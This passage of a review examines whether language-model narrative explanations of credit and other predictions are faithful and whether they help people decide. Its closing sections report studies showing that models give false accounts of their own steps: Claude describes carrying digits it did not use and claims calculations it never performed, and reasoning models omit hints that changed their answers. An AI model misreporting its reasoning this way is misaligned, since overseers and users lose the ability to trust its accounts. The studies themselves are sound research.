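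In this experiment, those changes happened to restore the truth, but if a real model behaved oddly, similar changes would hide it. For example, the pneumonia model treated asthma as a good sign, and doctors found the fault because they could see the strange term. A language model might well have written that asthma raised the patient's risk, as everyone expects, and nobody would have looked further. Written explanations may therefore be least reliable when developers or regulators most need them.

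### One audited loan application

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* describes a failure of this kind in lending. Its system estimates the risk of default by combining four tree-based models and a neural network, trained on a public set of 32,581 loan applications. To explain an estimate, it averages the scores from SHAP and LIME and passes the four most important factors, with their signs, to the language model phi-2. The prompt also contains the applicant's profile and an instruction to write two or three sentences on how the factors change the risk.

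The audited applicant is 34, rents their home, earns $92,000 and wants to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The system estimates a 94% risk of default. The largest factor is the size of the loan, at +0.33, roughly three times the next largest. Phi-2's story omits the loan size and describes the risk as "high due to their age, income, and home ownership status", with the business venture increasing it further. Renting did raise the risk, but the attributions for age (−0.01), income (−0.06) and the venture (−0.07) were negative, so the story reversed the direction of three of the four factors it named. The prompt's list of four factors did not include age, which phi-2 probably took from the applicant's profile.

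According to the paper, the attributions are part of the problem. Across many applicants, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features. The order of those eight features was much less similar, with a rank correlation of 0.43, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. LIME's top feature came eleventh under SHAP. Averaging the two produces a ranking that neither method supports. This is a real weakness in the first step, but the quality of the numbers can't explain why phi-2 contradicted them.

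The paper's other explanation is that phi-2 relied on what it had learned from ordinary text, in which business ventures are risky. That could explain what the story said about the venture, but not what it said about income. In the attribution, a good income lowered the risk, as anyone would expect, but phi-2 wrote that it raised the risk. Perhaps phi-2 treated every detail it was given about a high-risk applicant as a reason for the high risk.

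The paper concludes that a careful prompt is not enough and that a lender also has to check what the language model writes. It proposes three checks: every factor in the story should be on the supplied list, its direction should match, and the story should mention the largest factor. If a story fails, the lender should send a template letter instead. The paper describes these checks as cheap and says they need no further language model. That is true of searching for feature names, but telling whether a freely written sentence means "raised" or "lowered" is harder, and other researchers use a second language model for it.

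This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur. Phi-2 also dates from 2023 and is very small for a language model, with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). It was chosen because it could run on the same ordinary hardware as the scoring system.

### Sending the errors back to the writer

The errors found by checking a story can also be used to repair it. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* turned the extraction test into a loop. One call to a language model extracts the ranks, signs and values from a story, and ordinary code compares them with the SHAP table. The system then sends the writer a list of the features with errors and the type of each error, and the writer revises the story.

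The experiment used 100 stories from five datasets, including German Credit. The language model DeepSeek-V3 had written them, and the researchers deliberately chose the worst of four batches. About 30 of the stories contained at least one error. Five other models each revised the same stories twice. In the first version of the system, the revising model received only a description of the error, for example that the sign for a feature was wrong. In another version, it also received the correction.

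| Model | Correct ranks, before and after | Correct signs, before and after | Stories with an error after two revisions | The same, when the writer received the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.5% → 99.0% | 95.7% → 100% | 3 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 89.8% → 97.2% | 96.5% → 99.7% | 6 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90.5% → 94.0% | 96.0% → 98.0% | 14 | 7 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 89.8% → 88.7% | 95.0% → 97.0% | 21 | 5 |
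| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.7% → 86.3% | 94.0% → 97.5% | 23 | 12 |

The stronger models could find the right answer in the original table when given the error's location. The others mostly needed to be given the answer. Oddly, Claude did worse when it received the correction, partly because the instructions focused on reordering sentences, while Claude on its own also rewrote vague phrases. Neither a person nor a program can tell whether a factor that helped "slightly" mattered more than one that gave a "minor" boost. In its revisions, Claude called them the second and third most important factors.

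Some of the remaining errors were false alarms by the extraction model. When all five models read each story and voted on its meaning, only one of Claude's stories still failed. But the system uses the same test to improve the stories and then to grade them, and the researchers did not look for errors the test had missed, relying instead on the earlier finding that GPT-4o missed none. The figures probably make the stories look a little more accurate than they are.

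A good first draft helped more than further rounds of revision. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote its own first drafts and received the corrections, it reached 99.9% accuracy across ranks, signs and values. Longer explanations, with eight features instead of four, were harder to get right. Only 66% to 78% of their ranks were correct in first drafts, and 80% to 97% after revision.

Two other versions of the system added an agent that looked for awkward transitions and poor logical flow. The stories then read better but ranked the factors less accurately. With Claude, 25 to 28 of the 100 stories still contained an error at the end, hardly fewer than at the start. The agent would suggest putting all the favourable factors together, which broke the order of importance, or reversing a factor's direction to agree with common sense. A bank that edits its letters for style would have to check their accuracy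 again afterwards.

### Do some people get worse explanations?

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* gives the best recent figures on what happens without a repair loop. The researchers asked five language models to write narratives explaining decisions that had gone against 400 people, 100 from each of four datasets: German Credit, a survey of Saudi employees, Portuguese school records and American law school records. The predictive models had not used protected attributes such as sex, age, race or health. Each narrative had to explain the three features with the largest attributions, and a model from a different company extracted its claims. The researchers checked 100 of these extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct.

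| Writer | Wrong rank | Wrong sign | Wrong value | Wrong sign, German Credit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.4% | 5.6% | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| Mistral Large (2025) | 19.5% | 10.3% | 5.0% | 19.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 27.2% | 23.8% | 7.1% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.5% | 28.8% | 4.5% | 39.5% |

The best model rarely reversed a factor's direction, and later models probably do at least as well. But small models still seem to have this problem. Ministral 14B, released in December 2025, got almost a third of the signs wrong on the credit data. Some lenders may prefer a small model anyway, because they can run it on their own computers instead of sending customers' records to another company.

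In 86% of the sign errors, the explanation gave a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the bad decision. The letter about our applicant's employment contains this mistake. The smaller models made it with more than half of the favourable factors, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 3%. Having to justify a refusal pushes a model to find reasons for it, which may also explain why GPT-4.1 did worse here than GPT-4o did in the earlier test, where some people had good outcomes.

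The pressure to name risks is greatest when none of the top factors is a risk. For a third of the Portuguese students, all three of the largest factors pointed towards passing. In these cases, explanations from two of the models presented strengths as risks, and described students who had never failed a class as having "faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini's explanations also misstated facts. Some Saudi employees with outside job offers were described as having few, which the explanations suggested might show a lack of confidence.

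These errors affected some groups more than others, even though the language models made them regardless of who the person was. One to five years of work experience counted in favour of every Saudi employee who had it, but GPT-4o mini reversed its sign in 37 of 39 cases. That much experience was more common among women (53%) than men (26%), so the sign of the most important factor was right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

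To separate the effect of the facts in a profile from the effect of the person's group, the researchers generated each story in three ways: with the protected attributes in the prompt, without them, and with one of them swapped. When they relabelled young employees as older, the accuracy of GPT-4o mini's stories barely changed. The facts in the profile had caused the difference, so hiding a person's age or sex would not fix it. Hiding them also led GPT-4o mini to invent more facts.

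Some stories also mentioned attributes that the predictive model did not use. GPT-4o mini brought up health for 28% of the students in poor health and 2% of the others. In nearly half of these mentions, it wrote that health affected the outcome, although the prompt stated that the model had not used it. For these students, the story was false and probably hurtful, and they could do little about the supposed cause.

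Race and gender came up almost only in disclaimers. In the law school cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 included a note saying that neither had played a role in its letters to 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white ones. The note was true but took up space in a letter limited to 250 words. Letters to non-white applicants mentioned 15% of the less important features in their file when Claude was given their race, and 28% when it was not. Relabelling these applicants as white cut the share of letters with disclaimers from 38% to 10%, so the label itself caused the higher rate here.

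The researchers found no significant difference between groups when they used the two most expensive models and withheld the protected attributes. With 100 people per dataset, they could have missed small differences.

### What a perfect score leaves out

A story can pass all these tests and still describe the model poorly. It may agree perfectly with attributions that are themselves misleading, and it may leave a lot out. In the system that used phi-2, the four factors in the prompt accounted for 72% of an average applicant's total attribution, so even a flawless story would have omitted more than a quarter of it. That system also gave previous defaults almost no weight because the lender's internal grade already reflected them, so a letter based on its attributions might mention the grade but not the defaults behind it.

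The other problem is that the language model adds interpretation and advice. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* prints a letter by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that scored 100% for ranks, signs and values. It tells a German Credit applicant that the length of the loan counted most against them, followed by their low account balance, and that their credit history helped. It then says that a low balance "signals limited financial cushion", describes asking for a much shorter loan as the most effective step, and suggests borrowing less.

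The test covers none of this. The prompt gave no attribution for the loan amount, so the analysis provided no basis for the last suggestion. The advice about a shorter loan may be right, but a positive attribution for a 48-month loan does not guarantee that 18 months would have lowered the estimate. The lender could find out by rerunning the model with the shorter loan.

The remark about a financial cushion is harder to check. The attributions don't show why the model learned to treat low balances as it does, and two models could have the same attribution for different reasons. One might have learned from customers who ran out of money, and another from customers who kept their savings at a different bank. The extraction test records the reason a story gives for each factor, but there is nothing to compare that reason with.

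*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, warns against a broader version of the same mistake. Published papers have used attributions to claim that a feature caused a prediction, or that it matters more than another feature in the world outside the model. Standard methods support neither claim without a separate causal model and strong assumptions about how the data arose. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) adds that language models often supply the missing reasons from associations in ordinary text instead of patterns in the lender's data. It also doubts that they can handle tables of numbers properly at all. That seems too sweeping, since the best models now get nearly every sign right, although a correct sign is not evidence that the reason given after it is correct.

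Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to at least screen out unreasonable reasons by measuring their perplexity (how hard a language model finds them to predict):

$$\text{PPL}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_i\right)^{-1/N}$$

Here *N* is the number of words or word fragments in the sentence, and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability the language model assigned to each one, given those before it. "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". When the researchers rewrote 47 reasons by hand to make them less sensible, perplexity rose for 42 of them.

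The perplexity screen failed on the stories from the flipped tables. Perplexity should have risen, since the language models had to justify absurd claims, but it fell for two of the four models, which gave sensible-sounding reasons for the wrong directions. Even a perfect screen of this kind would measure only plausibility.

Some reasons imply a prediction that the lender can test on the model, though not on the SHAP table. An earlier story about our applicant said that debt counted against them because repayments probably took up much of their income. If that described the model, debt should matter less for people who earn more. But if a lender changed the income in the file and ran the model again, the result would not change, because our model does not use income, and the lender would have to drop the reason. "Limited financial cushion" can't be tested this way unless somebody first decides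 which features would measure a cushion.

It is safer to leave such reasons out or label them as general knowledge about borrowers. In the system by Musicco and colleagues, the reviewer has a separate instruction to check that the text describes the model's behaviour and doesn't make claims about causes. A bank that used the XAIstories prompt would be asking for outside knowledge in the letter that it cannot check.

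## Do explanations help people decide better?

An explanation can describe a model accurately without helping its reader. To find out whether it helps, researchers measure four outcomes: whether people like the explanation, whether they understand the model, how often they follow its recommendations, and how often they decide correctly. Success on one is poor evidence of success on another, since people can like an explanation that teaches them nothing or understand a model without making better decisions.

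### Following the model and being right

Reliance is how often a person follows the AI's output. It is appropriate when they follow correct outputs and reject wrong ones, so more reliance is not always better.

Suppose a bank tests a loan officer on 100 old applications whose outcomes it knows, and the software's recommendation is right for 80 of them. When the officer sees only the recommendations, they follow 70 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. They reject the other 10 wrong ones, so they make 80 correct decisions. The bank then adds a well-written story to each recommendation, and the officer follows 75 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. Reliance has risen from 80 applications to 90, but the officer still makes 80 correct decisions, by following 75 right recommendations and rejecting 5 wrong ones.

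For any decision with two options, the officer's accuracy is

$$A=p\,r+(1-p)(1-w)$$

where *p* is the share of the software's recommendations that are right, *r* is the share of right recommendations the officer follows, and *w* is the share of wrong ones they follow. An explanation improves decisions only if its effect on *r* outweighs any rise in *w*. Total reliance mixes the two, so it cannot show whether decisions improved.

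### What readers like and what they learn

Much of the evidence that people like narrative explanations comes from *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, which reports four surveys on XAIstories. In one, 66 people without data science training found the stories convincing in 93.2% of cases. In another, 36 data scientists found them convincing in 77.8% of cases. Only 38.9% of the data scientists felt that the stories made them more confident in their own understanding, but 91.7% expected the stories to have that effect on a general audience.

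In a survey about mislabelled pictures, 82 people wrote their own explanation of each error and compared it with one by GPT-4. They rated GPT-4's version at least as convincing as their own in 75.4% of cases. The figure was still 66.8% when GPT-4 had no information about which part of the picture had affected the label. Most of the appeal apparently came from the writing and GPT-4's general knowledge, not from the analysis of what had affected the label.

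The fourth survey measured understanding. It asked 68 people to act as bank employees and answer questions about a credit-scoring model, using a story for some applicants and a SHAP chart for others:

| Question | With a story | With a chart |
|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary best explains the assessment? | 83.8% correct | 33.8% correct |
| How would changing two features probably affect the decision? | 64.7% correct | 48.5% correct |
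| Which statement matches the story or chart? | 67.6% correct | 61.7% correct |
| Which credit decision would you make? | 44.1% agreed with the model | 44.1% agreed with the model |

The largest difference probably overstates the benefit of the stories, because the prompt required GPT-4 to end each one with a summary. This almost gave readers the answer when they had to pick the best summary. The second question is a better test, since people had to apply what they had read. The third difference was small enough to be due to chance. Each question also used a different applicant, so some cases may have been easier.

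The last row measures agreement with the model, not whether the decisions were correct. The stories helped people understand the model but did not make them more likely to reach the same decisions. That is not a problem, since someone can understand the model's reasoning and still think it refused a good customer.

People also misjudged how the stories affected them. In the same survey, 72.1% favoured stories over charts for speed, but they took 10.6% longer to answer with a story.

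This is a problem for studies that only ask people how well they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts and pictures produced by explanation methods, with and without text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96, and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. People who seldom used explanation tools gained the most. An earlier test with 63 people and text written by GPT-4o had similar results.

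The experiment had no comprehension questions and did not record whether people followed correct or incorrect predictions. Truss and colleagues suggest that a logical-sounding text may have created an illusion of understanding. Some of the texts may also have worked partly as advertising. The prompt included a request for "any relevant accuracy improvements", and the text about a faulty circuit board ended with a statement that pictures like this one had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That gives people a reason to trust the tool, but it doesn't help them understand why the model rejected this board. Perceived understanding rose more in the circuit board scenario than in any of the other six.

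Mittelstadt and colleagues had hoped for explanations that people could question. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) compared a language model that answered users' questions about a predictive model with a fixed list of questions and answers. Users of the conversational version scored 0.50 for understanding the model and 0.34 for spotting its errors, against 0.47 and 0.31 with the fixed list, but their own predictions were slightly less accurate. All these differences could easily have been due to chance. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit, although the researchers doubt that a larger sample would change much.

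### Persuasive stories and correct decisions

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether stories improve decisions. The researchers registered their hypotheses before analysing any data. GPT-4o used a list of facts about each person to predict whether adults in old US census records earned more than the equivalent of $108,000 a year today, and whether secondary school students passed a course. It was right for about three-quarters of the adults and two-thirds of the students.

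The researchers recruited 320 people online and assigned 40 to each of eight conditions. For each dataset, one group saw only GPT-4o's prediction. The other three also saw a story in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. To get the extreme version, the researchers requested a "propaganda and logical fallacies style" in the prompt. For one adult, a 28-year-old manager with a degree and large investment gains, the neutral story listed these facts and explained why they suggest a high income, while the extreme one called her "a beacon of success and prosperity in the land of opportunity".

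Everyone could see the person's details in a table. After six practice cases they judged 20 more, rated their confidence each time, and then learned whether they had been right. The stories were self-explanations, in which the language model gave reasons for its own answer. They were not based on SHAP values, so the experiment tests how people respond to stories, not how well a story conveys an attribution.

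Accuracy did not change detectably as the stories became more persuasive (*p* = 0.44), although Marusich and colleagues had expected it to fall. If the stories had no effect, differences at least this large would occur by chance in 44% of such experiments. The type of explanation accounted for about 1% of the variation in accuracy that remained after allowing for the dataset. The stories also had no clear effect on how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

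Reliance did change (*p* = 0.03), but the effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation. The neutral stories had the clearest effect, increasing reliance compared with the prediction alone, although the researchers had expected reliance to rise with persuasiveness. The persuasive stories had a similar but less certain effect (*p* just under 0.09). Reliance fell back with the extreme stories, perhaps because people recognized them as propaganda.

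To find out why more reliance had not improved accuracy, the researchers looked at right and wrong predictions separately. People who saw only the prediction followed GPT-4o noticeably more often when it was right than when it was wrong. With stories, people followed both right and wrong predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

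The lack of improvement is stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. If GPT-4o is right 70% of the time and a story makes people follow both right and wrong predictions 5 percentage points more often, the accuracy formula gives a gain of 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points. With 80 people per type of explanation and 20 decisions each, the experiment could easily have missed that. Such a gain would also come from following the AI more often in general, and a bank could achieve that without explanations by telling its staff to overrule the software less.

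Two other results count against the persuasive styles. People took much longer to decide after the extreme stories, even though timing started only once the whole text had appeared. Fewer people beat GPT-4o's accuracy after a persuasive or extreme story (18 and 19 out of 80) than after a neutral story (25) or with the prediction alone (24), though this difference could be due to chance.

GPT-4o was no longer a current model when the results appeared. The researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the stories differed between styles in much the same way. The researchers therefore don't expect newer models to change the outcome much, but they have not tested this on people.

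### Sounding right

Even neutral, reasonable stories can lead people to follow wrong predictions. One likely reason is that a language model can write a reasonable story for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, so the story does little to help people tell them apart.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a question, a language model's answer and its explanation, and then estimate the probability that the answer was correct. On multiple-choice questions, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, they would rate the correct one higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities would rank the correct answer higher 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information about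 reliability that the explanations did not convey.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. People rated the correct answer higher 54% of the time with explanations of roughly 65 to 115 words, and 57% of the time with a single sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". The difference could be due to chance.

Steyvers and colleagues then worked out what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal probability, so that "I am not sure" appeared only when the model was unsure. People's estimates became more accurate, but their own answers to the questions did not. Most participants lacked the knowledge to answer without the model, so knowing that its answer was doubtful was not much use to them. In the multiple-choice experiments they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different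 one, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they had rejected were right 39% of the time.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that a language model's explanations helped people judge whether claims were true, except when the explanation was convincing and wrong. When people made mistakes, their average confidence was still above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

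### The average over many experiments

These results might depend on the particular tasks or models, but meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, have similar findings. Most of these experiments use charts, highlighted text or confidence scores, so they are only indirect evidence about stories.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) compared people working alone, people with AI predictions, and people with both predictions and explanations. It found that people with both did better than people alone, but no better than people with only predictions, according to *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of research on heatmaps. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) puts the benefit of adding explanations at 0.07 standard deviations, which means an average person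 with explanations would do better than about 53% of people without them. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), an earlier experiment by some of Marusich's collaborators, also found that the predictions helped but the explanations added no specific benefit.

A company that compares staff using an AI that explains its predictions with staff who have no AI will usually find an improvement, and may credit the explanations for gains that came from the predictions.

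In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) used a stricter test, comparing people who had AI help with either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Across 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, people with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, though 0.64 better than people alone. Explanations made no significant difference, and the researchers suggested that the field should pay less attention to them.

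In *AutoAnalysis*, their latest analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found slightly more favourable evidence for explanations. They used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) and worse than the better of the two (by 0.35). This time, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people working alone (*p* = 0.002). This comparison is between different experiments, so the explanations may not have caused the larger gains. Experiments with explanations may also have had better AI or easier tasks. The researchers tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the result as a lead for future experiments.

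An average effect close to zero can also hide large effects in both directions. Haag's (2026) meta-analysis of 4,589 participants, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, notes improvements in some experiments and negligible or even negative effects in others. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support.

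### Where explanations helped

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, report the strongest positive results, including the figures in the circuit-board text. They tested heatmaps, which colour the parts of a picture that most influenced the model. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers looked for defects in pictures of 200 circuit boards. All of them saw the AI's quality score and a picture of a faultless board, and a randomly chosen group also saw the heatmap. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays.

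| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on faulty or diseased cases and the accuracy on the rest. The heatmaps did not slow anyone down, and 73.1% of the workers who had them did better than the AI alone.

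The row about wrong predictions is based on very few pictures, since the AI's error rates imply that it was wrong about only 5 of the 200 boards and 5 of the 50 X-rays. Most of the benefit therefore came from people following right predictions more often. Workers who saw only the score found 82% of the defects, while the AI found 93%. They evidently dismissed some correct warnings because they could not see what was wrong with the board. With the heatmap, workers also found 93%.

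*Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) found that, in a task that involved recognising activities in videos, people were faster and made fewer errors when the AI gave accurate explanations. They did worse with inaccurate explanations than with none. A refusal letter that gets the direction of a factor's effect wrong could therefore do more harm than one that gives no explanation.

*Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* (Biran and McKeown, 2017) is often used as an example of written explanations improving decisions. Biran and McKeown asked 33 people without financial training to buy or avoid anonymous stocks. A model predicted whether each stock would rise over the next ten trading days, and a program used templates to describe the evidence for the prediction, the evidence against it, and any normally present evidence that was missing. Compared with the prediction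 alone, text and a chart together raised satisfaction from 2.54 to 3.38 out of 5 and accuracy from 23.9% to 32.2%. People also agreed with the model less often (81% of the time rather than 85%), which Biran and McKeown took as a sign that the text helped them spot wrong predictions.

An accuracy of 32% is very low for a choice between two options, and the other published figures suggest why. People who saw only the prediction bought just 15.5% of the stocks that rose, and 56.6% of the stocks they bought rose. Together with the accuracy, these figures imply that about 79% of all the stocks rose. Buying every stock would have been right 79% of the time, but these people bought only about 22% of them. With text and a chart they bought about 31%, and buying the extra stocks at random would have produced most of the improvement. Even then, only 68% of their purchases rose, less than the 79% expected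 from picking at random. The text may have helped them judge the predictions a little, but it seems mainly to have made nervous investors less nervous in a rising market.

### Whether the reader can check the answer

In a review described in *How explainable AI affects human performance*, Fok and Weld suggest that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's prediction.

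This fits the circuit boards well. The heatmap directs the worker to one corner of the board, where a comparison with the faultless board shows within a few seconds that a component is missing. The idea also fits the lack of improvement in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, but only if "verify" means checking the answer, not the facts in the explanation. Readers could easily confirm from the table that the 28-year-old was a manager with a degree, but they still could not see her salary, and the story gave no facts beyond those in the table.

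The account can also explain why heatmaps helped novices almost as much as factory workers. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with people who had no experience of inspecting electronics, heatmaps improved their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the workers. People need the means to check, but expertise is only one way to have them. Spotting a missing component mostly takes good eyesight and a picture of what the board should look like.

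When people need knowledge to check an AI's answer, they decide worse without it. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People classifying bird pictures were right about 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than following the AI every time. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. The comparison concerns AI help in general, so it is only indirect evidence about explanations.

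The radiologists' results are harder to explain. They were trained to read X-rays and could check the exact area the heatmap marked, yet those with heatmaps overruled slightly fewer wrong predictions than those without. There were only five such X-rays, so this may be chance. Their ordinary accuracy still rose by about 8 points, because the AI was right about 90% of the X-rays and they followed it more often when it was right. A simpler account would explain this just as well, namely that explanations make people follow the AI more, which helps when the AI is very accurate. It would also explain why the same tendency achieved so little with GPT-4o, which was right only about 70% of the time.

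The two accounts differ on how people should respond to wrong predictions. People who are really checking should reject more of them, as the factory workers did, while people who are only becoming more trusting should reject fewer. An experiment to decide between the accounts would need to use the same AI and the same kind of explanation throughout, vary only how easily people could check the answer, and include far more than five wrong predictions. None of the experiments above did this. The successful ones also mostly used pictures, so the results could partly reflect a difference between pictures and prose.

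Lending is closer to the census task than to the circuit boards. A loan officer can't verify a prediction that an applicant will default, because the outcome is in the future, but can check some of the facts behind it, such as the dates of late payments. A sentence saying that late payments "suggest that the applicant has begun to struggle" contains nothing the officer can look up.

The applicant may be better able than the officer to check such details, since they know whether they missed a payment in March. But people in these experiments judged strangers, stocks, pictures or quiz answers, so the experiments did not test whether an explanation helps people find a mistake in a decision about themselves.

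## How does this relate to research on the inside of models?

The explanation methods covered so far mostly work from outside the model, by changing the facts of a case and running the model again. Interpretability research studies the computation inside a model, mainly in neural networks and especially in large language models. Its researchers rarely aim to write explanations for people such as refused applicants. But some of their newest tools produce ordinary prose, and their experiments can check whether a language model's own account of a decision is true.

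### Finding the steps inside a model

A neural network transforms its input in many layers. Between layers, the information exists only as long lists of numbers called activations. If a language model read our applicant's file and recommended a refusal, its activations would contain any information it had computed about the debt and the late payments, but a person would learn nothing from looking at the numbers.

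Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced individual answers through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from the AI company Anthropic. They worked in three stages:

1. They trained a replacement model that approximately reproduces the original's activations with 30 million artificial units, only a few of which are active at a time. A unit often responds to one recognisable thing, such as Texas, whereas they found that an ordinary neuron usually does several unrelated jobs.
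2. For one prompt, they drew a diagram of how the units influenced each other and the answer. They left out weak connections and grouped units with similar meanings.
3. They went back to the original model, suppressed or strengthened the activity that matched a group of units, and checked whether the answer changed as the diagram predicted.

(Interpretability researchers call these units "features", which is a different use of the word from the input facts of a credit model.)

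In one test, the researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". According to the diagram, activity for Dallas led to activity for Texas, which combined with activity for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas activity with California activity, which they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

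This resembles lowering the debt in a loan file and running the model again, except that the researchers changed an intermediate step rather than an input. A SHAP explanation could show that "Dallas" mattered to the answer, but not that Claude had used Texas as an intermediate step, because the word "Texas" does not appear in the prompt.

| | Narrative explanation | Interpretability research |
|---|---|---|
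| Object studied | One decision, usually through the model's inputs and outputs | Activations and pathways inside the model |
| Audience | Applicants, loan officers and other users | Researchers, developers and safety teams |
| Question | Why did I get this result, and what would change it? | What computation produced this output? |
| Test of correctness | Change a fact in the file and see whether the output changes as the text implies | Change an internal step and see whether the output changes as the diagram predicts |

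The internal method is still far from practical for a bank to use on every letter. It gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. Even in those, the diagrams captured only a small part of the computation. The replacement model also doesn't match the original exactly, so the researchers had to add correction terms that nobody can interpret. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needed a few hours to understand the diagram for a prompt of tens of words.

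### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. Lindsey and colleagues found two main paths to this answer, which run in parallel.

One path estimates the size of the sum. Units for adding something near 57 feed into a unit for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into one for a sum near 92. The other path works out the last digit. Units that respond to a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate what amounts to an entry in a memorised addition table, which gives a sum ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

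The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It wrote that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). Schools teach this method, and a reader would have no reason to doubt the explanation. But when the researchers traced the answer in this longer conversation, they found the same units as before, so Claude had not switched to the schoolbook method in anticipation of the question. The paths they found produce 95 without carrying, though the tracing misses too much to prove that no part of Claude carries a 1.

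The explanation is wrong because Claude learned to explain addition by imitating text in which people describe carrying the 1, but learned to add through training that strengthened whatever computation gave the right answer. The Frogger network had a similar problem, since it learned its remarks from human players and not from the program whose moves it explained.

The addition-table unit was also active in text that contained no written sums, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude had to predict the year. The journal was founded around 1960, and 1959 + 36 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the unit for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, Claude predicted 1998, which is good evidence that the unit does what its label suggests.

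But Claude's explanations are sometimes right. In another test, the reason it gave for its answer was a real step in its computation. The prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in her upper abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances and wrote that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, but the researchers found activity for it inside the model. When they suppressed that activity, Claude's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disorders.

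Anthropic describes a similar contrast in arithmetic. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found internal activity for the intermediate step it had written down. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of it. These are single cases, so they show that Claude's account of its steps can be supported by its internal activity or lack that support, but not how often each happens.

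### Hints that models do not mention

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), by other researchers at Anthropic, measured one kind of omission across many questions. The researchers tested reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

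Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Claude's reasoning tended to be longer when it left the hint out, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

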